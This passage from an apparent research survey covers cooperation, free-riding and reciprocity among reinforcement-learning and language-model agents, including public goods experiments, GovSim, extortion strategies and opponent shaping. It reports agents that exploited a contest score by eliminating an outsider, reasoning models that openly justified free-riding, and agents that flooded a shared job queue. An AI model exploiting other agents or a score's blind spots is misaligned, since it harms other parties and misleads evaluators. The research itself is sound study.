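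Meylahn and Schäfer predict which behaviour will dominate from the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions at each equilibrium. When the gap is small, a few unlucky rounds can reverse the ranking of the two actions, and the agents leave the equilibrium. Comparing the gaps for win-stay lose-shift and always defect predicted which kind of behaviour would dominate in simulations, with F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Cooperation dominated for some payoffs and learning settings. This is consistent with *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), in which two learners end in high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection depending on their learning rate and discount factor.

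### Who meets whom

Patience helps only if an agent's future partners respond to what it does now. In a population, that depends on who meets whom. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 deep Q-learners on networks and had neighbours play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent saw only its opponent's previous action. They generated 100 networks of each of three types and ran each network for 100,000 rounds.

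In dense networks, where Son and colleagues randomly linked each pair of agents with a probability above 0.2, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. An agent with many neighbours rarely meets the same strategy twice in a row, which they compare to a lower discount factor. At their payoffs, the folk-theorem threshold for cooperation is a discount factor of 0.2. The agents were patient enough in theory, with γ = 0.99, but frequent changes of partner offset this patience.

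The distance between agents also mattered. In one type of network, the researchers rewired the links without changing their number. Mutual defection stayed below 60% of interactions when the average path between two agents was longer than 3.5 links, and could exceed 90% when it was shorter than 3. Their explanation is that defection spreads from neighbour to neighbour and takes longer to cross a sparse or stretched-out network.

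In another experiment, agents could choose their partners. When they saw an opponent's identity and only its last action, mutual cooperation fell below 30%, but it was above 50% when they saw the identity along with the last five or ten actions. Son and colleagues attribute the drop to cooperators having more to learn than defectors. A defector needs to learn only how to exploit the partner it picks, while a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against each of its exploiters separately. An agent that can't tell individuals apart applies one rule to everybody, so what it learns from one exploiter protects it against the rest.

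### From single choices to whole policies

In all these games, "cooperate" is a button. Outside the laboratory an agent has to work out how to cooperate, over many steps and with a limited view, and one kind of behaviour may be much harder to learn than the other. Leibo and colleagues introduced sequential social dilemmas in 2017 to capture this. Their test for whether a world is such a dilemma works as follows:

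1. Choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks.
2. Label policies below one threshold as cooperative and those above another as defecting. Policies in between get no label.
3. Let the policies play each other in every combination and record the average long-run returns.
4. Enter these returns as R, S, T and P and check the inequalities.

"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" trained pairs of independent deep Q-learners on two games. In one of them, Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. Firing earns nothing directly, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often where apples grew back slowly or where removal lasted a long time. They mostly left each other alone where apples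 were plentiful.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, each wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are within that radius. A larger radius or group bonus led to more joint captures. Some pairs learned to meet first and hunt together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for the other.

Both games can produce a prisoner's dilemma in the payoff test, but larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this difference to which behavior is harder to learn, since hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting as a pair takes more skill than hunting alone.

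In both games, agents defected more when they were more patient, contrary to what one might expect from the folk theorem. In Gathering, the benefit of removing a rival comes later. Patience can therefore support aggression that brings lasting control, although it supports cooperation when defection brings punishment.

The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 units by default, so the results are weak evidence of how size affects today's models. DeepMind's announcement, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), likened the agents to the rational agents of economics, but the paper's claim is limited to cooperation that arises by habit, without deliberation.

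### Measuring cooperation

Once cooperation is no longer a button, researchers have to infer it from results. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) proposed four measures for groups. For n agents with total rewards R₁ to Rₙ in an episode:

- **Efficiency**, or collective return, is the sum of all rewards, usually divided by the length of the episode.
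- **Equality** is 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ Rᵢ). It is 1 when all agents earn the same.
- **Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. If they strip a resource early on, it is low.
- **Peace** is the average number of agents that are active, and not sitting out after a hit.

Two agents that earn 5 each have the same collective return as two that earn 10 and 0, but equality is 1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. Collective return can therefore hide exploitation, and equality is 1 even when the agents are equally poor.

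These measures don't test whether agents can cooperate with partners they didn't train with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (DeepMind, 2021) introduced about 85 scenarios to test this, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) extended the suite. Researchers train a focal population in a known environment, then mix it with background agents it has never encountered. The focal agents are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode. The score is their average return.

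In 2023, outside teams competed on this score in a contest with four environments and 51 unseen scenarios, as Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest*. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* says the scenarios released for development included visits to "grim reciprocators", which retaliate forever after one to three defections. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best earlier baseline.

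The contest's winning entry used rules that its developers wrote by hand for each environment, so it had learned nothing. In a game about claiming territory, its agents began with a fixed sequence of moves and treated any neighbour that didn't perform it as an outsider. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the background agents badly off. In one episode, two focal agents eliminated the only outsider and then shared the territory peacefully. This was scored as a success because the outsider's return wasn't included in the score. The organisers concluded that future contests should use several measures of welfare, and suggested tracking what happens to the background agents.

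A later analysis by Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Beyond the high score*, strengthens the doubt about what the contest measured. They estimated each entry's abilities from its results in scenarios that did or didn't call for skills such as reciprocity. The top entries did especially well where no such skill was needed, while some lower-ranked ones seemed better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The estimates are rough because only a few scenarios tested some of the skills.

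The successor contest, in 2024, used agents built on language models that are now two years old. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports moderate success for some agents in negotiation, but serious difficulty when agents had to persuade others or enforce norms.

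## Free-riding: who pays for what all enjoy

In a two-player dilemma, a defector harms one partner, who knows who did it. In a group, the harm is spread across everyone, and it can be hard to tell who caused it. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of group dilemma. In a public goods dilemma, an agent must give something up to provide something everyone shares, such as a clean river. In a commons dilemma, an agent can gain by using up something everyone shares, such as the fish in the river.

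Free-riding means benefiting from what others contribute without contributing anything oneself. With a common resource such as a fishery, agents contribute by holding back, so the free-rider is the boat that keeps fishing while the others stay in port.

### The public goods payoff

In the standard public goods game, each of n agents has e tokens and decides how many of them, cᵢ, to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by r and divides it equally among all the agents, including those that gave nothing:

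payoffᵢ = e − cᵢ + (r/n)(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ), where 1 < r < n.

Each token given returns r/n to the giver, which is less than the token was worth, and r to the group as a whole, which is more. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used seven agents, 20 tokens and a multiplier of 1.6. If all seven share one pot, a token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent that gave it. The payoffs are then:

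| Other agents giving all 20 | Payoff from giving 20 | Payoff from giving 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.57 | 20.00 |
| 2 | 13.71 | 29.14 |
| 4 | 22.86 | 38.29 |
| 6 | 32.00 | 47.43 |

An agent gets 15.43 more by giving nothing than by giving everything, however many of the others give. Yet each agent gets 32 if all seven give everything and only 20 if nobody gives. At least five of the seven have to give everything before the givers do better than they would if nobody gave.

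### When a low contribution isn't free-riding

An agent that contributes little may be unable to do more. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, separated inability from unwillingness. Groups of ten language-model agents were told to maximise the group's revenue, and they had to complete tasks using information that other members held. Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the information exchange at a time.

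When a program made all the requests and the agents only had to answer them, groups of OpenAI's o3 completed 15% of the achievable tasks. When a program answered all the requests, they completed 95%. The o3 agents could evidently do the work but often didn't send information. This wasn't free-riding, because they gave up nothing by sending it. GPT-4.1-mini completed only 30% and 14% in the same two tests, which suggests that it couldn't do the work. These are 2025 models, so the method will stay useful longer than the scores.

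A free-rider benefits from what others contribute and could contribute too, but would have to give something up to do so. The "lazy agent" in a team with a shared reward isn't a free-rider, because it saves nothing by staying idle.

### Why large groups find it harder

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent can answer a defection by defecting. In a group, an agent that punishes a free-rider by no longer contributing also hurts everyone who contributed, and they may mistake it for another free-rider.

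Suppose seven agents follow a group version of grim trigger, in which everyone gives 20 until somebody doesn't, and then nobody gives again. Giving is worthwhile if the discount factor γ is at least (47.43 − 32)/(47.43 − 20), or 0.56. With the same multiplier, the threshold is 0.25 for two agents and 0.62 for 70. Accidents are a bigger problem. If each agent fails to give by accident in 5% of rounds, a pair gets through a round without an accident 90% of the time, a group of seven 70% of the time, and a group of 70 only 3% of the time, so a large group that punishes every lapse will punish almost constantly.

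The patience thresholds assume that a larger group divides the same benefit into smaller shares. Some goods aren't divided this way. A warning about a software bug, for example, is as useful to each of 70 readers as to each of seven. If every agent's return stayed at 0.23 per token, the threshold for 70 agents would fall to about 0.05 because each would lose so much if cooperation ended, but accidents would be just as frequent.

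Language-model agents also seem to think less about influencing others in a group. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons models gave for their choices in four social dilemmas. In a three-player public goods game, the models cited their own payoff in about 90% of their justifications and the effect on the other players in comparatively few.

### Clean Up and Harvest

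In the public goods game, agents contribute by choosing an amount. Hughes and colleagues built two grid worlds in which agents must learn how to contribute.

In Clean Up, five agents collect apples in an orchard for a reward of 1 per apple. Apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough, and waste steadily builds up in it. Cleaning the river earns no reward, and an agent has to leave the orchard to do it. Each episode starts with slightly too much waste for apples to grow, so at least one agent has to clean before any of them can collect apples.

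In Harvest, apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby, and once agents have stripped an area, nothing grows there again. Each agent does best in the short run by picking as fast as it can, but the group does better if everyone leaves some apples on the trees.

Hughes and colleagues tested whether these worlds were social dilemmas by forcing some agents to cooperate or defect. In Clean Up, the forced free-riders couldn't clean. In Harvest, the forced cooperators couldn't pick apples where few were left. Comparing the returns for different numbers of cooperators confirmed that both worlds were dilemmas.

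Ordinary independent learners did badly in both. In Harvest, their collective return rises early in training and then declines, a pattern that *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) also reports. The decline is probably because agents strip the trees faster as they get better at finding apples.

Free-riding explains only part of the failure in Clean Up. If nobody cleans, there are no apples for a free-rider to take. An agent also has to discover that cleaning produces apples, even though the apples appear later and in another place, and other agents may eat them. Hughes and colleagues therefore treat the problem as one of linking actions to delayed results as well as one of conflicting interests. One remedy they tested was inequity aversion, a built-in dislike of unequal rewards.

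Groups that produce plenty of apples may still depend on one cleaner who receives little reward. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained agents to take account of one another's results in Clean Up, Harvest and a game in which some agents must pull a lever at a loss to themselves so that others can escape. The most productive settings often left one agent with almost no reward.

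### Who pays for punishment?

Costly punishment lets a group target a free-rider without giving up the public good. The punisher gives up some of its own payoff to reduce another agent's payoff by more. In the version of Clean Up and Harvest that Wei and colleagues used, an agent can fire a beam that lowers its own payoff by 1 and its target's by 50. In the seven-agent token game, each punishment token lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and the target's by 3.

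Suppose one of the seven members gives nothing while the others each give 20. The free-rider gains 15.43, so the others need six punishment tokens, which take away 18, to make free-riding unprofitable. If the free-rider then starts giving 20, every other member gains 4.57 a round. A member that paid for all six tokens recovers the cost after two rounds if the free-rider keeps giving 20. Members that paid for no tokens gain the same 4.57 a round and have no cost to recover.

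Punishment is therefore also a public good, and each member would prefer that someone else provide it. This is the second-order free-rider problem. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) models it with three strategies: defectors give nothing, cooperators give but never punish, and punishers give and also give up some of their own payoff to fine every defector in their group. In any group with defectors, cooperators earn more than punishers. If agents copy whoever earns most, punishers can dwindle until defecting is profitable again.

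A group can avoid this by handing the job to one member. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) describes a game in which a leader sees everyone's contributions and can deduct from any other member's balance. The rules provide no way to fine a leader that free-rides. The arrangement also partly restores a central coordinator, since one member can now change everyone else's payoffs.

### The 2025 experiment with a choice of institution

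Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether language models would pay for enforcement. They adapted an experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had run with people in 2006. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each round went as follows:

1. Each agent chose between an institution that allowed punishments and rewards and one that didn't.
2. It received 20 tokens and decided how many to give to its institution's pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided among that institution's members.
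3. In the institution with sanctions, members could spend up to 20 further tokens on one another. A reward token cost 1 and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment token cost 1 and took away 3.

Agents saw their own last five rounds and anonymous records of everyone's choices. They couldn't talk, and their labels changed every round, so no agent could build a reputation. The instructions explained the rules without naming a goal. An agent earned 52 a round, including the sanctioning tokens, if everyone gave everything and nobody used sanctions, and 40 if nobody gave anything.

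The table counts an agent as a free-rider in any round in which it gave five tokens or fewer.

| Players | Mean tokens given | Free-riders | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | near 0% at the end | 92.9% at the end | 1.66 | not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
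| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Each contributed less than any of the four conventional models. In groups of o1-mini, contributions fell towards zero, and the model's explanations openly described free-riding as the best strategy. Changing the multiplier or presenting the game as a community project left the contrast between o1-mini and Llama largely intact.

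It is still too simple to say that reasoning models free-ride. At medium effort, o3-mini always gave more than five tokens and usually stuck to a moderate contribution. Its average contribution also rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens as reasoning effort increased, although the high-effort figure and o1-preview's each come from a single run.

High contributions didn't guarantee high payoffs either. Llama gave five tokens more than GPT-4o but earned less, because its agents spent some of their gains on punishment. At high effort, o3-mini earned less than the 40 tokens agents would get if nobody gave or punished.

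To enforce cooperation, people punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) later cast further doubt on whether punishment works on language models as it does on people. When it added a punishment stage to a public goods game, contributions did not rise for models of any size tested. Human free-riders who are punished punish others more in the next round, but punished agents showed no noticeable increase.

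### Does reasoning make models free-ride?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) is consistent with the findings of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. It found that o1 contributed and punished less than GPT-4o, and lowered cooperation in mixed groups. Evidence from 2026 suggests that reasoning matters less than training and instructions.

Tewolde and colleagues instructed each agent to maximise its own points and found that newer models defected in one-shot dilemmas whether or not they reasoned first. Even GPT-4o free-rode in about 80% of its public goods decisions, although it had never given five tokens or fewer in the 2025 experiment. The games also differed in other ways, such as length and number of players, but the contrast shows that a contribution rate from one set-up is a poor guide to the rate in another.

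Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, three of them public goods games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer predicted its rate better than its reasoning ability did. Extended reasoning made hardly any difference in the two models tested with and without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39–40% of the time either way, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with extended reasoning and 28.5% without. These rates aren't specific to public goods games, but they are evidence against a general rule that reasoning destroys cooperation.

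Training can lower contributions before a model learns to reason at length. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of seven small open models in 200-round games. When each contributed token returned 0.8 to its giver, models trained only to predict text contributed 60% of the time. After training on example answers, they contributed 43% of the time. When each token returned 0.4, the rate fell from 57% to 34%. Later training on preferences or rewards changed the average contribution only slightly.

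Whether a model reasons about old grievances or future gains also affects how much it contributes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied how many past rounds agents could see. In the public goods game, Llama-4-Scout cooperated 83% of the time when it saw two rounds and 46% when it saw 80. Across several games, removing the written reasoning often reduced this decline. But training Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning brought its cooperation in the public goods game close to 100%.

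Stronger reasoning may also make models follow the payoffs more closely, whether those favor cooperating or free-riding. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) included a game in which cooperating is best for the individual as well as the group. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated every time, while models that didn't reason first sometimes failed to.

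### Shared resources

The best-known test of language models on a commons is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Agents share a lake, a pasture or a river. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the resource holds up to 100 units and all agents harvest at the same time. Whatever remains then doubles, up to the 100-unit limit. If the resource falls below 5 units, it collapses. A game lasts up to 12 rounds, and in the original version the agents talk between harvests.

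Five agents can each take 10 units every round, because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. Together they collect 600 units over the whole game. If each tries to take 12, the pool starts the second round at 80 and the third at 40. The third harvest empties it, and the group ends up with 160 units in total.

Only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failures occurred because the models couldn't reason about the long-term effects of harvesting. GovSim's results are therefore weak evidence of free-riding, since an agent that doesn't foresee the collapse isn't knowingly exploiting others' restraint. Larger models also did better, as expected if ability was the obstacle.

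More capable models still deplete shared resources. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, in versions of Clean Up and Harvest with hidden rules. In the new Clean Up, agents had to find out which pairs of tools removed which kinds of waste. In the new Harvest, the value and regrowth of apples depended on their colour and ripeness. Teams of five copies of the same model played five trials on the same map. The agents could use notes to carry over what they had learned, but they could not communicate with each other.

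Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both worlds and discussed the dilemma explicitly in its notes. Even so, every team eventually exhausted the apples in Harvest. In Clean Up, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on. Some of this may have been useful specialisation, since different agents knew different tools, but only eating apples earned a reward, so the agents who cleaned lost out. Guo and colleagues tested each model on only three configurations per world, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the failure they shared.

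In groups that mixed different models, one cooperative agent kept the river clean in Cleanup, though this lowered its own return. In Harvest, a single agent couldn't stop the others from depleting the apples. One agent can sometimes supply a public good alone, but an agent that harvests less leaves more for the others to take.

Letting agents write their own rules doesn't necessarily help. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five GovSim agents drafted laws as short programs and voted on them. The laws could fine or expel members, or move resources between them. When the fishery could no longer feed all five, agents readily proposed laws that would remove someone to save the rest, but almost never passed them. The votes against these laws are hard to call free-riding, since many people would also refuse to expel a member.

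### The flooded job queue

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a commons closer to ordinary computing. Agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

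That is one accepted job for about every 20,500 requests. The ratio exaggerates the number of jobs that failed, because a program that sends 30 requests a second may be requesting the same job each time. It still shows how much traffic the agents generated for very little work.

No agent in this experiment contributed to a service that others used without contributing, so this wasn't free-riding on a public good. Whether it was a commons dilemma depends on what would have happened to a single agent that slowed down while the rest kept going. If it would have lost its place to faster rivals, each agent gained by adding to the congestion, just as each agent in Harvest gains by picking one more apple. If it would have got at least as many jobs through, the flood was a coordination failure that helped no one. Anthropic gives no results for agents that polled at different rates, so we can't tell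 from the figures which it was.

Anthropic emphasises that copies of one model in the same situation tend to choose the same action, so a habit harmless in one agent can overwhelm a shared system when all of them have it. The proposed remedy is a forum where agents can agree on how often to make requests. Agreement would be enough if each agent did best by slowing down once the others had. If an agent still benefited from making more requests, each could free-ride on the others' restraint, and someone would have to spend effort and resources enforcing the limit.

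## Reciprocity: answering others and shaping how they learn

When only two agents interact, each can respond to the other directly without hurting anyone else. A reciprocator cooperates with a partner that cooperates and stops when the partner stops. An altruist gives something up for the other's benefit whatever the other does. Against a permanent defector in the prisoner's dilemma table, an altruist earns 0 in every round and the defector earns 5. A reciprocator soon switches to defection, and both then earn 1. An agent can therefore reciprocate without caring about the other's welfare. It can also respond to how its partner treated others, if it knows the partner's reputation.

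### Tit-for-tat and accidents

The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It won Robert Axelrod's computer tournament of prisoner's dilemma strategies, but its success depended on which strategies it faced. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments of different types and found none that did well in every type.

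Tit-for-tat works poorly when agents make mistakes. If two tit-for-tat agents are cooperating and one defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, while the first goes back to cooperating. They then take turns defecting, for an average payoff of 2.5 each instead of 3, until another mistake either restores cooperation or starts a run of mutual defection. In the long run, even a tiny rate of random errors leaves the pair in each of the four possible outcomes a quarter of the time.

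Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after a defection, which stops what *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* calls "retaliatory cascades". If both agents forgive one defection in three and make accidental moves in 5% of rounds, both cooperate in about 77% of rounds, compared with 25% for strict tit-for-tat. An agent that always defects earns 2.33 a round against generous tit-for-tat, more than the 1 it earns against the strict version but less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

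### Extortion

In the long run, tit-for-tat gives both players the same average score. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a family of strategies that also tie the two scores together, but unequally. An extortion strategy makes its player's surplus (average score minus the mutual-defection payoff of 1) a fixed multiple of the partner's. The partner can't change this ratio, whatever it does and however much it remembers.

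One of their examples has a ratio of 3. The extortioner looks only at the last round:

| Last round (extortioner's move first) | Extortioner's surplus | Partner's surplus | Extortioner's surplus minus 3 × partner's | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

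The result has a shorter proof than Press and Dyson's, which uses determinants. If the extortioner's last move counts as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, the change from that number to its chance of cooperating next is always the fourth column divided by 26. After both players cooperate, for example, the chance is 11/13, a change of −2/13, or −4/26. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because a cooperation rate can't keep rising or falling forever. The fourth column must therefore average zero too, so the extortioner's surplus is three times the partner's.

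The partner's best reply is to cooperate every time. The extortioner then defects in 4 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73, while the partner averages 1.91. This is a poor result for the partner, but always defecting would earn it only 1. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family of strategies, with a ratio of 1.

A partner that only adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score will give in to extortion. In Press and Dyson's simulations with a ratio of 5, all ten versions of such a partner ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. A partner that understands that the extortioner might change its strategy can instead refuse to cooperate, which lowers both scores, in the hope of better terms. Refusing is pointless if the extortioner's strategy is fixed.

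Two fixed extortioners end in permanent defection, because if each one's surplus has to be three times the other's, both must be zero. This is one reason to expect extortion to do poorly in a population where successful strategies spread, and *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that its advantage would be short-lived. The extortioners' mutual defection also makes it surprising that extortion can lead to cooperation once both agents are learning.

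### Learning with the other's learning in view

Extortion works on a partner that learns. Opponent shaping generalizes this idea. An agent chooses actions both for their immediate reward and for their effect on how another agent learns. The "opponent" can be any other agent, including one it is trying to cooperate with.

The method that started this line of research is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns, each of which depends on both. An independent learner, which this literature calls a naive learner, follows its own gradient as if θ₂ were fixed:

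θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂),

where ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁ and δ is the step size. A LOLA agent instead proceeds as follows:

1. It assumes that agent 2 is naive and is about to change its parameters by Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂), where η is agent 2's assumed step size.
2. It aims to maximise its return after that change, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂).
3. For a small change, this is approximately V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).
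4. It differentiates this expression with respect to θ₁. Since Δθ₂ itself depends on θ₁, a new term appears.

The resulting update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The last term in the update multiplies ∇₂V₁, which is how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's policy changes, by ∇₁∇₂V₂, which is how a change in agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns. The full derivative would also include the effect of θ₁ on ∇₂V₁, but Foerster and colleagues leave this out to concentrate on shaping.

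This term's effect in the prisoner's dilemma depends on memory. If neither agent remembers anything, and they cooperate with probabilities p and q, the term equals −η(4 − p) before multiplication by δ. It pushes agent 1 further towards defection, because with these payoffs, more cooperation from agent 1 only makes defection more tempting for agent 2.

Now let agent 1 copy agent 2's last move with probability r and defect otherwise, while agent 2 still cooperates with probability q. Agent 1 then cooperates in a fraction rq of rounds, and the average payoffs are

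U₁ = 1 + 4q − rq(1 + q) and U₂ = 1 + 4rq − q(1 + rq).

At r = q = 0.5, the slopes are:

| Quantity | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ∂U₁/∂r | −0.75 | Reciprocating more lowers agent 1's payoff now |
| ∂U₁/∂q | 3 | Agent 1 gains when agent 2 cooperates more |
| ∂²U₂/∂r∂q | 3 | Reciprocating more gives agent 2 more reason to cooperate |

A naive agent 1 follows the first slope alone and reciprocates less. A LOLA agent follows −0.75 + 3 × 3 × η, which is positive if η is above 1/12, so it reciprocates more. Agent 2 then benefits too, because at q = 0.5 it gains by cooperating more whenever r is above 1/3. The extra term can make it worthwhile for a self-interested agent to reciprocate.

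Foerster and colleagues tested pairs of agents that remembered only the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma, which gave each agent −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, LOLA agents ended up playing tit-for-tat with a probability of 81% and averaged −1.06 a round. For naive learners, the figures were 20.8% and −1.98. When LOLA agents had to estimate gradients from samples of play, their figures fell to 66.4% and −1.17.

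"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (LOLA) also used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a small grid. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour takes 2 points from that agent. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when each agent had to infer the other's parameters from its behaviour.

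### Where LOLA's assumptions fail

LOLA assumes that the other agent takes one gradient step on its own return, at a known learning rate. To calculate that step exactly, a LOLA agent also needs the other agent's parameters and rewards, which a competitor is unlikely to reveal.

Even with that information, two LOLA agents model each other wrongly, because each assumes the other is a naive learner. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) call this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. This can be disastrous in the game of chicken, which Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) tested in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. In their version, both agents get 0 if they swerve and −100 if they crash. If only one swerves, it gets −1 and the other gets 1. LOLA agents drove straight to teach the other to swerve, and they averaged −85.96 when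 playing each other.

An obvious fix is to assume that the other agent uses LOLA too. But that agent should then assume the same, which creates an endless series of levels. Foerster and colleagues found that adding one level brought no benefit against an ordinary LOLA agent. Willi and colleagues showed that the series doesn't always converge. They instead trained neural networks to find a pair of updates in which each agent correctly anticipates the other's. These updates converged for a wider range of assumed step sizes and achieved nearly the best total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, though not through tit-for-tat.

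Willi and colleagues also proved that consistency doesn't fix LOLA's tendency to leave stable solutions that ordinary gradient learners would keep. Researchers had blamed this fault on the agents' mistaken assumptions about each other.

### Shaping over many updates

LOLA looks only one step ahead. Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, learns to shape over a long series of updates, by trial and error in a larger "meta-game" in which each move is a whole episode:

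1. The M-FOS agent observes both agents' latest policies or, in larger games, a record of the last episode.
2. It chooses the policy that it will use in the next episode.
3. The agents play the episode, and its return is the M-FOS agent's reward for that move.
4. The other agent updates its policy by its own learning rule, and the next episode begins.

Training maximises the total return over the whole series, which was 100 episodes in the prisoner's dilemma. The M-FOS agent needs no formula for how the other learns, because it can observe the effects. With the same payoffs as in the LOLA experiment, the average scores were:

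| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA, naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS, naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS, LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS, M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner did worse against M-FOS than it would have by always defecting. The M-FOS agent first played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperative, then alternated between an extortionate policy and plain defection. Because the naive learner changed its policy only gradually, it always responded late. The result against LOLA is less secure. Lu and colleagues obtained it by training the M-FOS agent with a genetic algorithm, but when they used PPO instead, both agents scored close to mutual cooperation.

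Two M-FOS agents cooperated, mostly through tit-for-tat, but the training schedule helped. Each agent first met only naive learners, then gradually met more copies of itself. Lu and colleagues introduced this schedule because simply training two such agents together is unstable, and the result depends heavily on their starting point.

### Advantage alignment

M-FOS has to experience many complete learning histories. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, derived a much simpler update by assuming that the other agent maximises its own return and becomes exponentially more likely to choose an action as that action's value rises. It uses advantages, which measure how much better an outcome is for an agent than it expected in that state. In ordinary policy-gradient learning, an agent makes an action more likely if its own advantage A₁ is positive. Advantage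 alignment replaces A₁ at time t with

A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ [ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k) ] A₂(t),

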